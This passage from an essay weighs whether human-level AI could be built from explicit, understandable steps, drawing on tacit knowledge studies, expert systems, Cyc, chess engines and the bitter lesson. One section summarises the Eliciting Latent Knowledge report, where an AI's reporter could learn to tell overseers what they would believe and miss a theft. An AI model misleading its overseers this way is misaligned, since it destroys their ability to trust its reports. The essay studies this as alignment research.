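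The formula is still an understandable step. It gives a reason in terms of speed and balance, and a physics student can check it in minutes. Cyclists can't use it because they can't measure the angle and do the calculation before they fall, but a machine with a lean sensor and a steering motor could use it. The example shows that people need tacit knowledge to ride a bicycle, but not that riding one requires knowledge nobody can state. Reading X-rays was a better example for Polanyi, since nobody had a formula for it.

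Polanyi also argued more generally that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". Someone who has never seen a car can learn a driving manual by heart, but still has to work out which parts it refers to and how to carry out its instructions. Further written instructions would need interpreting too. Computers, like Turing's clerk, carry out rules without interpreting them, but the steps are then too small to give a reason in the terms of the subject. A reason always depends on a reader who already knows what the words mean. Leahy's premise can still hold, because an understandable step only has to make sense to an informed person, and being informed includes having a lot of tacit knowledge.

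Four years earlier, Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, had conceded that people can replace some tacit knowledge with explicit inference by turning their attention to its parts. For instance, studies of skilled movement can identify muscular acts that the performer could not describe. He thought such studies were always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered every fragment still has to find the knack of combining them. How much of a skill people can spell out is therefore partly an empirical question.

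### Laboratories that could not follow the instructions

For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories copied the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in 1970. Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and of the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

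In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes how someone could fail to build a working laser from a correct circuit diagram. The diagram shows which parts connect, but not how far apart they can be. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, which someone working from the diagram would naturally put on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode would then be so long that its high inductance, meaning that it resists sudden changes in current, would stop the laser from working. Someone who had visited another laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

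Laser builders could also spend effort on details that did not matter. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, and could not do so. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American one built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

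Some of these failures occurred because scientists withheld information, not because it couldn't be put into words. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always included enough to show that it had done the work, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins also acknowledged that he had chosen a new, experimental field because it suited his thesis. His study is strong evidence that the written record of a technique can be incomplete, but it does little to show that nobody could have completed it.

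His later work separates these possibilities. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows an attempt to measure the Q of a sapphire crystal, a number that expresses how slowly its vibration dies away. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures.

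A team in Glasgow finally obtained a high value after working alongside a physicist from Moscow. He hung the crystal on a much shorter thread than they had used, and made trial runs without waiting for the best possible vacuum. The thread was fine silk and needed a little grease, which he sometimes applied by drawing the thread across the bridge of his nose. Too much or too little grease spoiled the result, and the experimenters judged the amount by eye. They also learned to keep making tiny adjustments for days past the point where they would previously have accepted a poor reading as the true one.

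Collins used the case to sort tacit knowledge into five kinds. Scientists may hide a detail or have no room to print it. They may not realise someone else needs to hear it. They may be able to show something they cannot describe, such as the right amount of grease. They may have a useful habit without knowing that it matters. The fifth kind consists of abilities, like speaking one's native language, that people exercise without knowing how, and philosophers dispute whether anyone will ever explain these fully. Collins thought this last kind played no part in what Moscow passed on to Glasgow, because both groups already shared a scientific language.

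The other four kinds are less of a problem for Leahy. Scientists can publish what they left out, and as they understand an experiment better, they learn to state things they didn't know they knew. For example, anyone can now write down that the capacitor must sit close to the electrode. But Leahy's reason for the premise looks weaker, because he assumed that everything people share has to be put into language, and the Glasgow team got much of what it needed by watching someone work in person.

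### Techniques that worked before anyone could explain them

Medicine has many techniques that people could describe completely but not explain. William Morton demonstrated ether as an anaesthetic in Boston in October 1846, and surgeons elsewhere were using it within months. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that the potency of an anaesthetic closely follows how well it dissolves in olive oil, which suggested that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of cells. Later research pointed to proteins instead, and scientists still cannot fully explain how anaesthetics work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane did not show until 1971 that it works by blocking the body's production of substances called prostaglandins.

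Surgeons in 1847 could not explain why ether made patients unconscious. They used it because it had worked on previous patients, a reason that colleagues could check and act on. Leahy's chain was therefore unbroken if it requires only reasons that others can follow, but broken if it also requires an explanation of ether's effect.

Whole societies can depend on techniques like this. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of manioc, a root that can release cyanide. For many generations, people have handed down a long procedure for making it safe without knowing what several of the steps are for. The article argues that such knowledge works well as long as conditions stay the same. If the usual materials run out, someone who does not know what a step achieves cannot tell what to use instead.

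From 1795 the Royal Navy issued lemon juice to sailors, which prevented scurvy, though nobody knew about vitamin C. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which seemed equivalent but supplied far less of the vitamin. Scurvy then broke out on the Arctic expedition of 1875, and some doctors came to doubt that citrus juice had ever been the cure. The navy had good reason to use lemons because they had worked, but it did not know which property a substitute needed to share.

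Engineers have used trial and error in much the same way. The developers of an improved TEA laser told Collins that they had replaced rows of pins with fins and, when the fins worked poorly, added wires near them to disturb the electric field. The discharge improved, but not for the reason they had in mind. One of the developers had four conflicting theories of how the device worked.

Chip manufacturing, which is part of Leahy's own example, also depends on recipes that engineers cannot fully explain. When Intel moves a process from its development plant to another factory, its engineers follow a policy called "Copy Exactly". They copy the equipment, settings and procedures down to the finest details, including many that nobody has shown to matter. Copying everything may be cheaper than finding out what matters, but it means that a working factory is not evidence that people understand each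 step.

*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex, 2022) describes an experiment on how far such improvement can go without understanding. Participants tried to speed up a wheel with four spokes by moving a weight along each spoke. They worked in chains, so each person could build on earlier attempts, and the wheels got faster from one generation to the next. The original researchers concluded that people can improve a technology without understanding why it gets better. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* notes that another study with the same set-up found that understanding did help. A later repetition, *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, found that participants bring general technical knowledge to a supposedly unfamiliar device, so they were probably never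 working without relevant knowledge.

Derex also points out that the wheel has a best possible arrangement. Technology keeps advancing only if people make use of additional natural phenomena. Early bicycles had pedals fixed to the front wheel, so manufacturers made that wheel ever larger to gain speed, until the bicycles became dangerously unstable. The chain drive removed this limit by separating the bicycle's speed from the size of its wheel. This does not prove that progress needs explanations, because people sometimes discover a new phenomenon by chance. But someone who knows why large wheels are fast has a much better idea of what a replacement would have to do.

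### Artefacts built together with an explanation

*Search versus design* explains better than Leahy does why so much engineering is understandable. It distinguishes two ways to make something. In search, a process tries many candidates and keeps whatever scores best on some measure, as in training a neural network. In design, people build something from materials they understand and arrange it so that they can say what each part does. The essay calls such a description a "helpful story" if it is both simple and accurate enough that people who rely on it are not harmed or surprised.

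When designing a system, engineers alternate between putting pieces together to see what works and reorganising them into parts that others can use without knowing the details. A programmer might write a long, tangled calculation and then turn it into a function with a one-line description, such as "finds the lowest point of this curve", which is all the next programmer needs to know. If engineers skip the reorganising, they soon lose track of how the system works and fall back on trial and error. But they also choose the wrong parts if they divide up the work before trying anything.

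The essay describes an informal test of this account, in which its author programmed for about five hours and stopped every ten minutes to make notes. Most of the work felt like following familiar recipes, and very little felt like searching through possibilities. At one point an online service returned the error code for "forbidden", and the author spent some time trying to fix the login. Trying different requests showed that the service also used this code for projects that did not exist. This is one person's report on one small project, so it illustrates the account more than it supports it. It does show that engineers can use trial and error to correct a simple but inaccurate explanation, as well as to manage without one.

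Two definitions in the essay show the gap in the coordination argument. The essay calls an artefact with a helpful story an "abstraction layer". A "comprehensible artifact" is an abstraction layer whose parts are also comprehensible, and so on down, with only a limited amount of work joining the parts at each level. A car meets both definitions, but a neural network that tells cats from dogs is only an abstraction layer. Anyone can learn to give it a picture and read the label, but nobody can divide its inside into parts with clear jobs.

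People need only abstraction layers to coordinate. A surgeon can use ether, and a programmer can use the network, by relying on a simple description of what goes in and what comes out. When thousands of people cooperate to build a computer, this shows that each could describe their part to the others, but not that every part was understandable at every level. Many parts of a computer are, because engineers deliberately built them that way, partly because they had to repair and extend the machine and a description of inputs and outputs is little help when a part fails.

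### Opaque tools in present-day science

Scientists now use neural networks as research tools, so the process that Leahy took as his model now includes opaque inferences. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that this is often harmless. If a network only helps scientists find a hypothesis, and they justify it by other means, the justification doesn't depend on knowing how the network worked.

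One of his two cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians can describe a knot by geometric quantities, such as volumes and lengths, and by algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. They suspected that the two were connected but did not know how. A research team trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, where guessing would have given 25 per cent. The team then measured how strongly the prediction depended on each input and found that three mattered most. From these, mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured a relation between it and the signature. They constructed knots that broke their first version, revised it, and proved that for every hyperbolic knot K

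|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, c is a fixed constant, and vol and inj are the volume and the injectivity radius. These last two describe the knot's geometry, and they limit how far the slope can be from twice the signature. Anyone who checks the proof can ignore the network. One could object that measuring the importance of the inputs was already a way of looking inside the network. Duede answers that the mathematicians understood the inputs from the start, and could have found the important ones more slowly by trying different combinations.

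His other case is predicting where aftershocks will occur after an earthquake. Researchers divided the Earth's surface into small blocks and trained a network to predict which would have an aftershock. They measured how often it ranked a block with an aftershock above a block without one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network scored 0.85. The researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three, all related to stress in the rock, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not considered these relevant. They could then judge a theory built on the three quantities by its own predictions and its fit with physics.

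The earthquake case weakened in 2019, when Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score using a standard statistical formula with two adjustable numbers, compared with more than 13,000 in the network. This does not affect Duede's logic, but it suggests that the researchers did not need an opaque model to make good predictions. An opaque tool can outperform the existing theory just because nobody has tried a better simple one.

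Duede's argument doesn't apply when scientists treat the network's output as the finding itself, as he says they do in protein-structure prediction. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and working out the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain, and biologists can look up more than 200 million of its predictions. If someone asks why a protein has the predicted shape, the only full answer is the network's arithmetic. Duede thinks a good record on test cases supports such a result but usually isn't enough to justify it by the standards of a scientific discipline.

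This seems a little too strict for AlphaFold. Its developers tested it in a blind contest, in which the organisers withheld laboratory measurements of the proteins' shapes until the predictions were in. AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure. A biologist who relies on a high-confidence prediction is in much the same position as the surgeon with ether, or the doctor whose colleague's hunches have a known rate of success. Often the prediction is also only a hypothesis. If a chemist uses it to design a drug and then measures whether the drug binds to the protein, the measurement justifies the claim that it binds.

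However, the record covers only the kinds of cases that people have tested. DeepMind warned users that it had not validated AlphaFold for predicting the effects of mutations, although the program will produce a shape for a mutated protein as readily as for any other. Biologists can't explain how the network reaches its answers, so they have to test it further to learn where it is reliable. The navy had the same problem when it replaced lemons with limes, because it didn't know why lemons prevented scurvy.

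Justifying a hypothesis separately also doesn't explain why an opaque system proposed that hypothesis and not another. Every proposal might pass its test, as a machine-checked proof does, while the system steered research towards some questions and away from others for reasons nobody could see. This hardly matters for a network that ranks properties of knots, but it would matter for an AI that ran a whole research programme. Duede's argument was not meant to cover such an AI.

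### The premise that survives

Leahy's claim that no step involves a magic black box is too strong. Doctors used ether and aspirin for decades without knowing how they worked, and biologists now build on AlphaFold. His reason is also incomplete, because people can coordinate around anything whose use they can describe, and they teach some skills by demonstration.

A weaker version of the premise holds up well. In science and engineering, people build on a result when others can check the grounds for relying on it, whether those are an explanation or a record of tests. People often find the explanation later, and it is useful because it lets them predict what will happen when conditions change. Leahy's original premise is closest to true in software and circuit design, where engineers choose the parts and can arrange them to be understood. It is weakest in medicine and the handling of materials,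 where people have to work with things they did not design.

An AI is software, so its builders could arrange its parts in the same way. If they copied science as people actually practise it, they would also include some opaque parts, each with a clear description and a record of tests, which is close to what Conjecture proposed. They could not cite the computer as proof that a chain with no opaque inference can produce such achievements. The surviving premise also covers only how people check and share ideas, so it leaves open whether explicit steps could replace the intuition that Greenberg described.

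## Whether explicit steps are enough to reach human-level intelligence

Leahy's second premise is that the success of science and engineering shows that human-level ability requires only steps people can follow. His evidence was finished work, such as blueprints and textbooks, which does not record how people thought of each step. Coming up with understandable steps may therefore take inferences that nobody can explain.

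### Following a chain and finding one

Anyone who can multiply can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051. It is harder to start with 8,051 and find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to it. One person could divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime in turn, and would succeed on the twenty-third attempt. Another might notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7² and get (90 − 7)(90 + 7) at once. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms the answer in both cases but doesn't show how either person found it.

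Trial division doesn't require noticing anything, and each of its steps is easy to understand. Given unlimited time, the same fully explicit approach can find any solution that a machine can check, because the machine can list every candidate in order and test each one. In practice this is usually useless. For example, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible 100-character programs if each character is one of 50 symbols. The approach also needs an explicit test, and nobody has written one for whether a research idea is worth a year's work.

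Leahy's existence proof therefore applies to the computer but not to the people who made it. It shows that people with brains, paper and institutions are enough to build a computer. To conclude that an AI with no opaque inference would also be enough, someone would have to show that understandable steps can replace what the brains contributed.

In an interview with The Great Simplification (2025), Leahy defined AI as software that does things people "don't know how to write as code", and artificial general intelligence as software that can do any intellectual task a human could do on a computer, at least as well. On these definitions, his argument depends on people writing down the abilities that nobody has yet managed to write down. The definition of AI also excludes some successes of explicit methods. In the 1960s researchers treated route-finding and symbolic calculus as AI problems, but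 people now know how to program both, so they count as ordinary software.

### The case that intelligence has principles people can learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think people could eventually understand intelligence. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they begin by noting that people have often been wrong to doubt that something could be understood. Lord Kelvin, for instance, wrote in 1903 that biologists were coming to accept a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry, but biology has not needed one since.

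They also argue that the regularity of intelligence suggests there are general principles behind it. Fire burned in similar ways in many places, which hinted at a common cause long before anyone knew the chemistry. Similarly, people invented nuclear reactors with the same kind of brain that evolved while they were chipping hand-axes, whereas bees can build hives but not dams. If people had needed a new specialised brain area for each invention, there might have been no general principles to find.

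Some of these principles are already known. In probability theory, for example, the likelihood ratio measures exactly how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂), the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true. If a test is positive for 90 per cent of people with a disease and 10 per cent of people without it, a positive result favours the disease by a factor of nine. Other work defines what makes one hypothesis simpler than another.

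These are good reasons to expect a science of intelligence, but Leahy needs more than general principles. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people who understand fire may never be able to predict which fragment of a log will become the first ember. A language model, they also accept, may have no description that is both complete and short, because the machinery behind one behaviour could be spread over a thousand places in the network. A particular inference is more like the ember than like the theory of fire. Their example of a mother who predicts her child's behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain do also supports Polanyi. It shows that behaviour has a structure people can learn, but she has learned it without being able to write it down.

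There is also a mathematical limit on how simple a powerful mind can be. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg showed this for programs that predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. For any such program, there is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of the one it predicts, so the program gets every digit wrong. This sequence is only slightly more complex than the program, because a copy of the program plus an instruction to flip its answer will generate it. A short program must therefore fail on some simple sequence, and a program that can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity must be very complex, even with unlimited computing power.

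Legg's theorem rules out a few elegant equations that predict everything, but it does not rule out a human-level AI made of understandable steps, since people cannot predict every sequence either. Something complex can also be understandable. An encyclopedia, for example, is extremely complex in this technical sense, but people can read any article in it. The theorem suggests that most of what a capable system contains will be detailed knowledge about the world, so its builders need a way to acquire that knowledge.

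### Why training may acquire knowledge more cheaply than science

The most careful argument that understandable methods may need too many resources to reach human-level intelligence is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center. It describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then chooses a sequence whose predicted pictures look good to people. If a thief replaced the diamond with a fake, the pictures might still look good. The AI may have information about the swap, because it had to work out what would happen in order to predict the pictures.

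The researchers want to train an extra part, called a reporter, to answer questions honestly using what the AI knows. The trouble is that the reporter might learn to give whatever answer a human viewer would believe. Both kinds of reporter get full marks on examples where people can see what happened. One possible remedy is to have AI assistants teach people about the world until they understand everything the vault's AI does, so that they can write harder examples. The argument against this remedy goes as follows:

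1. The vault's AI got its knowledge by gradient descent, the training method that adjusts weights in whatever direction improves the predictions.
2. People improve their knowledge by "doing science", which here includes reading, arguing and experimenting, and they make changes that they understand.
3. The changes made by the two processes do not correspond to each other, so for any given kind of knowledge either process could need less computation.
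4. It is therefore plausible that training assistants to teach people everything the AI knows would take far more computation than training the AI did.
5. The researchers want a method that costs only slightly more than training the AI alone, so that developers have no economic reason to take the riskier route.
6. On that budget, even the best human understanding may lack some fact that the AI uses. A reporter limited to human understanding would then pass every test but miss a theft that depended on that fact.

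Their example of such a fact is a property of transistors that people have not discovered and that an attack could use to corrupt the computer's memory. To make the fourth step plausible, they compare training a more powerful AlphaFold with training a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Training the second model might well cost much more.

This argument is weaker than it may first appear, because it comes from a search for methods that work in the worst case, where one plausible situation in which a method fails is enough to reject it. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that someone could defeat the argument by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. To meet the fifth step, they would also have to show that science takes about as many resources. Nobody has shown either of these things, or that science falls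 far short of gradient descent in practice.

The third step also allows science to be the method that needs fewer resources. In the aftershock predictions, a simple formula did as well as a network. People may also be able to understand a model they could not have discovered. The report compares this to aliens handing humanity the code of a simulation that contains us. Working out its rules from scratch might take tens of thousands of years, but matching the code to familiar objects might take only a few. However, people would then understand the model only after training had produced it, and Leahy wanted the understanding to come first.

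### Programs made from experts' rules

Researchers have already tried to build AI from explicit human reasoning, in programs called expert systems. An expert system consists of hundreds or thousands of rules of the form "if this is the case, then conclude that". Programmers got the rules by interviewing specialists, and the Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems* (1985) calls these rules "very explicit statements" of how experts reason.

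MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. If a doctor asked why, it could list the rules it had actually used to reach its advice. Under one rule, bacteria in the blood, found in a culture from a normally sterile site and likely to have entered through the gut, were probably *Bacteroides*. The rule had a certainty of 0.7 on a scale up to 1. If a second rule supported the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.4, MYCIN combined them as 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82. People could follow this calculation, but the 0.7 was an expert's judgement, and the program contained no reasons for it.

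Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Eight outside specialists rated its prescriptions and those of nine human prescribers, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 55.5 per cent for five Stanford specialists and 30 per cent for a medical student. The best Stanford specialist scored 62.5 per cent, only two fewer acceptable ratings out of 80, so MYCIN was comparable to the experts rather than clearly better.

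The researchers attributed this partly to the program's thoroughness. It never left out a rare disease, and it always used clues such as a week-long headache, which pointed to tuberculosis. However, both MYCIN and the doctors worked from written summaries, after someone else had examined the patients and decided which observations to record.

R1, later called XCON, checked and completed computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers could choose from hundreds of parts, and the program worked out which parts were missing from an order and how to fit them all together. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how he built a first version with about 250 rules in three months. It handled simple orders, so he guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had about 750 rules, because the special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task.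 In a formal test on 50 orders, it made 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than the human staff normally worked out.

The specialists could not simply tell McDermott what they knew. They noticed a gap when they saw the program, R1, make a mistake, and discussing one mistake often brought out several more rules. For two parts of the job, they swore they had told him everything, but they had not. Nor had anyone told him that when an order was incomplete, the factory preferred to assemble what it had and ask the customer about the rest. R1 instead added the missing parts, as its builders had intended. Over eight months in 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders, although roughly a fifth of the problems came from the reporter's own confusion.

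This knowledge was tacit in Collins's sense that people did not realise others needed to be told it. DEC gradually got most of it into the program. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*.

Maintenance became the main difficulty. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, who worked at DEC, called it probably the largest cost of an expert system. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is about a dozen changed rules every working day. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC developed a new programming language for its successor.

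Most of this turnover came from changes in DEC's products. Wright (1993) cites a company estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of the product knowledge in the system changed each year, and a neural network would have needed new training for the same reason. But McDermott also found that adding knowledge piece by piece made the program convoluted and harder to understand. A careful rewrite in 1980 cut it from 750 rules to 500 while adding some abilities. Even when each rule makes sense, a program with thousands of them can become one that nobody understands as a whole, unless somebody keeps reorganising it.

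Builders of expert systems also had to choose how small to make the steps. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, divided such systems into "low-road", "middle-road" and "high-road" ones. The high-road systems reasoned from basic principles, but they took such small steps towards solving a large problem that they were usable only for research. Practical systems relied on experts' shortcuts, which were faster but left out the reasons why they worked.

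### Cyc and the problem of common sense

Expert systems contained no knowledge outside their subjects. MYCIN had rules about bacteria but none stating that patients are people or that the dead do not need antibiotics. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in Texas to write down the everyday knowledge that such programs lacked, for example that a person who leaves a room is no longer in it. He hoped that with enough of this knowledge Cyc could learn the rest by reading.

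A much-repeated story from the early years shows how Cyc's reasoning could go wrong. Its knowledge base included the facts that people have no electrical parts and that a man named Fred was shaving with an electric razor. Cyc treated Fred and the razor as one object during the shave, so it output a question about whether Fred was still a person. The inference was absurd, but the staff could follow it and see which assumption to correct.

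By 2017 Cyc contained about 25 million rules and assertions, and its staff had spent well over a thousand person-years on it. Companies and government agencies used it for specialised tasks, but it never learned most of what it needed by reading and never came close to the general ability of later language models. Its programmers had to add more than a thousand specialised reasoning procedures because a general method of logical deduction was too slow with so many statements.

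Cyc is strong evidence that writing down common sense takes a lot of work, but weaker evidence that it is impossible. If common sense amounts to a billion statements and a person can write 100 a day, the job would take 40,000 person-years, which is less than TSMC's staff work in a year. An industry could do that much work if people knew what to write and the collection of statements stayed manageable. But XCON's experts could not list what they knew about computer parts without seeing mistakes, and people probably find it even harder to list what they know about everything else.

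### Hand-written rules for speech and vision

People recognize what they see without knowing how they do it. Someone can describe a cat as an animal with pointed ears and whiskers, but a program receives a picture as a grid of brightness values. A picture 200 points wide and 200 high has 40,000 values, and many of them change when the cat turns its head. The program can't use a rule about pointed ears until another rule finds the ears in those values, and experts can't state that second rule because they don't know how they recognize an ear.

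Early vision programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Later ones computed hand-designed descriptions of small patches of a picture and learned only how to combine them. In 2012 researchers entered a neural network called AlexNet in a contest to label photographs. Programs could make five guesses for each picture, and AlexNet missed the right label 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the next-best team. Hand-designed descriptions soon disappeared from the leading entries.

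Speech recognition changed earlier and more gradually. In the 1970s, the US defence agency DARPA funded several groups that wrote programs using knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. The approach that eventually won used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of unobserved states, roughly the successive sounds of a word. A program estimates from recordings how often each state follows another and what noise each state tends to produce. It then looks for the words that maximize P(sound | words) × P(words), so a word sequence scores well if it fits the recording and is something people are likely to say.

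Hidden Markov models are much easier to understand than modern neural networks. People can explain the purpose of each part and why the formula works, although the model learns its parameters from data. Their success in speech recognition is evidence against hand-written rules, but not against systems whose parts have clear purposes. Later neural networks recognised speech much better, but most of their parts have no clear purpose.

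### Chess, from Deep Blue to learned evaluation

Chess is the best case for explicit methods. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Deep Blue as a superhuman AI that people fully understand, because programmers wrote its code by hand and can say what every part does. It beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining up to 200 million positions a second and scoring each with formulas that engineers developed with grandmasters' help. The formulas rewarded features such as a safe king or a rook on an open line.

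In the narrow field of chess, a program produced excellent moves without any opaque inference. It didn't need intuition to suggest moves because it could start with every legal one. However, it examined 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in a three-minute move, while a human player considers a few hundred at most. People understood the method, but nobody could follow the whole calculation behind one move. Chess also has exact rules and only about 35 legal moves in a typical position, whereas a scientist looking for a theory has no complete list of candidates and no rules that settle which one is best.

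AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess and trained by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and an explicit search used these suggestions and estimates to look ahead. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, it won 155 and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. The network made most of that searching unnecessary, but people could not read how it evaluated positions. Researchers have since taught grandmasters some of the network's ideas.

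In 2020, Stockfish's developers combined the two approaches by adding a small neural network to score positions while keeping the fast explicit search, and the program became much stronger. By 2024 they had removed all the hand-written scoring formulas. They kept the search, which includes many rules for skipping unpromising moves. Volunteers wrote these rules and tested them over tens of thousands of games.

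Search is an important part of these programs. DeepMind measured its effect in the game of Go with AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, which had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone. A gap of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one, so at a gap of 2,130 points, the program was far weaker when it relied on judgement without explicit steps.

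### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error in computers, drew a general conclusion from this history. In Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper.
2. Building human knowledge into a program helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the added knowledge makes it harder to use more computation.
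3. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.
4. So in the long run, programs based on search and learning overtake programs based on human knowledge.

He added that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should build in only the methods for discovering things and leave out what people have already discovered. This is again the difference between product and producer, since Sutton wanted a program that could reach the conclusions of science itself, rather than one filled with them.

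The history supports the fourth claim well in the areas Sutton discusses, which are chess, Go, speech and vision. But he chose these examples to make a point and did not count cases where built-in knowledge kept its value. XCON, for example, was profitable for years at a job that conventional programs had failed to do. Modern vision networks also contain some human insight. Many use convolution, which applies the same small calculation at every position in a picture because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. Sutton mentions convolution but treats it as the little built-in knowledge that remained after researchers discarded the rest.

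His lesson is about human knowledge rather than understandable steps. Search, one of the two methods he recommends, can be completely explicit. Deep Blue is both one of his examples of general methods winning and Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a system that people understand. Someone who took the lesson seriously could still try to build a program that discovers things by explicit search and records its reasons. The history is less encouraging about learning, because the methods that learned best in all four areas were neural networks that people could not read.

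In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares accepts that the fastest route to more powerful AI probably reveals little about how it works, but he maintains that there is something to learn about how AI solves problems internally. As one test of real understanding, he suggests that researchers write small programs by hand that do part of what a trained network does and that nobody previously knew how to write. If they could keep doing this for larger parts, they would be using training to discover abilities and then making those abilities explicit.

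A reader of the post disputed the idea that researchers were more scientific before they had working AI to study. The reader cited the Wright brothers, who found that much of the published data on wings was wrong, made their own measurements, and solved steering once they had a good enough glider. If AI is similar, people may need capable, partly opaque systems before they can learn enough to build understandable ones.

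### Impossible or only expensive

None of this evidence rules out reaching human-level ability with explicit steps, but nobody has shown that steps with understandable reasons are enough. Expert systems had such reasons and matched specialists, but only in narrow fields. Deep Blue beat the best human chess player, but used far too many steps for anyone to follow. Cyc had readable reasons and remained much less capable than people.

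The costs are of different kinds and would have to be reduced in different ways. Cyc's builders spent mostly on human labour, which automation could reduce. DEC spent money keeping thousands of rules consistent while its products changed. Deep Blue needed a lot of computation, which has since become much cheaper. *Eliciting latent knowledge* discusses the computation needed to find knowledge in a form people can understand. Cheaper computers might not help with that, because they make ordinary training cheaper too.

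A method that needs too much computation is impossible in practice. No foreseeable computer will search 10¹⁷⁰ programs, for example. Even a moderate slowdown matters if developers compete, because a company that insists on understandable steps could fall behind one that doesn't. Conjecture hoped its systems would be powerful enough to speed up safety research before anyone deployed a general AI, so its plan depended on how soon such systems could be built as well as whether they could be built at all.

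### Language models as a source of intuition

Leahy argues that hand-written systems failed because their builders lacked a source of intuition, which language models now provide. A programmer no longer has to write down that a person holding a razor is still a person, because a language model trained on ordinary text will rarely get this wrong. The model can also turn a doctor's rambling notes into the facts that a program like MYCIN needs, suggest which possible step to try next, and help write and revise rules, which was the most expensive part of running XCON.

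Chess engines show that learned judgement can work inside an explicit search. Mathematics is an even clearer example, since a language model can propose steps in a proof and the proof checker Lean can check them. But both fields have exact rules. In most of science and everyday life, people would have to judge the model's suggestions themselves or wait to see how they turned out.

The reply also changes Leahy's claim. If language models have to supply the intuition, then explicit steps alone are not enough, and the second premise fails in its original form. Leahy can still claim that explicit steps combined with some opaque but limited judgement are enough, and Conjecture described its design as such a combination. Later hybrid systems built on language models test that claim directly.

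Sutton's argument may also apply to the explicit part of such a system. If its builders make the language model follow a fixed human procedure, a stronger model might do better without that procedure, just as Stockfish did better without its hand-written scoring formulas. But Stockfish's developers kept the search because it turned extra computation into better moves. An explicit structure that lets the system explore and check more possibilities is therefore more likely to last than one that only records how people used to do the job.

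People can understand more of a hybrid system when its model supplies judgement in small steps, because they can ask for a reason at each step and check it. If the model supplies something as large as the central estimate in the Riemann proof, people have almost no chance to do this.

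## Whether hard problems can be split into small understandable steps

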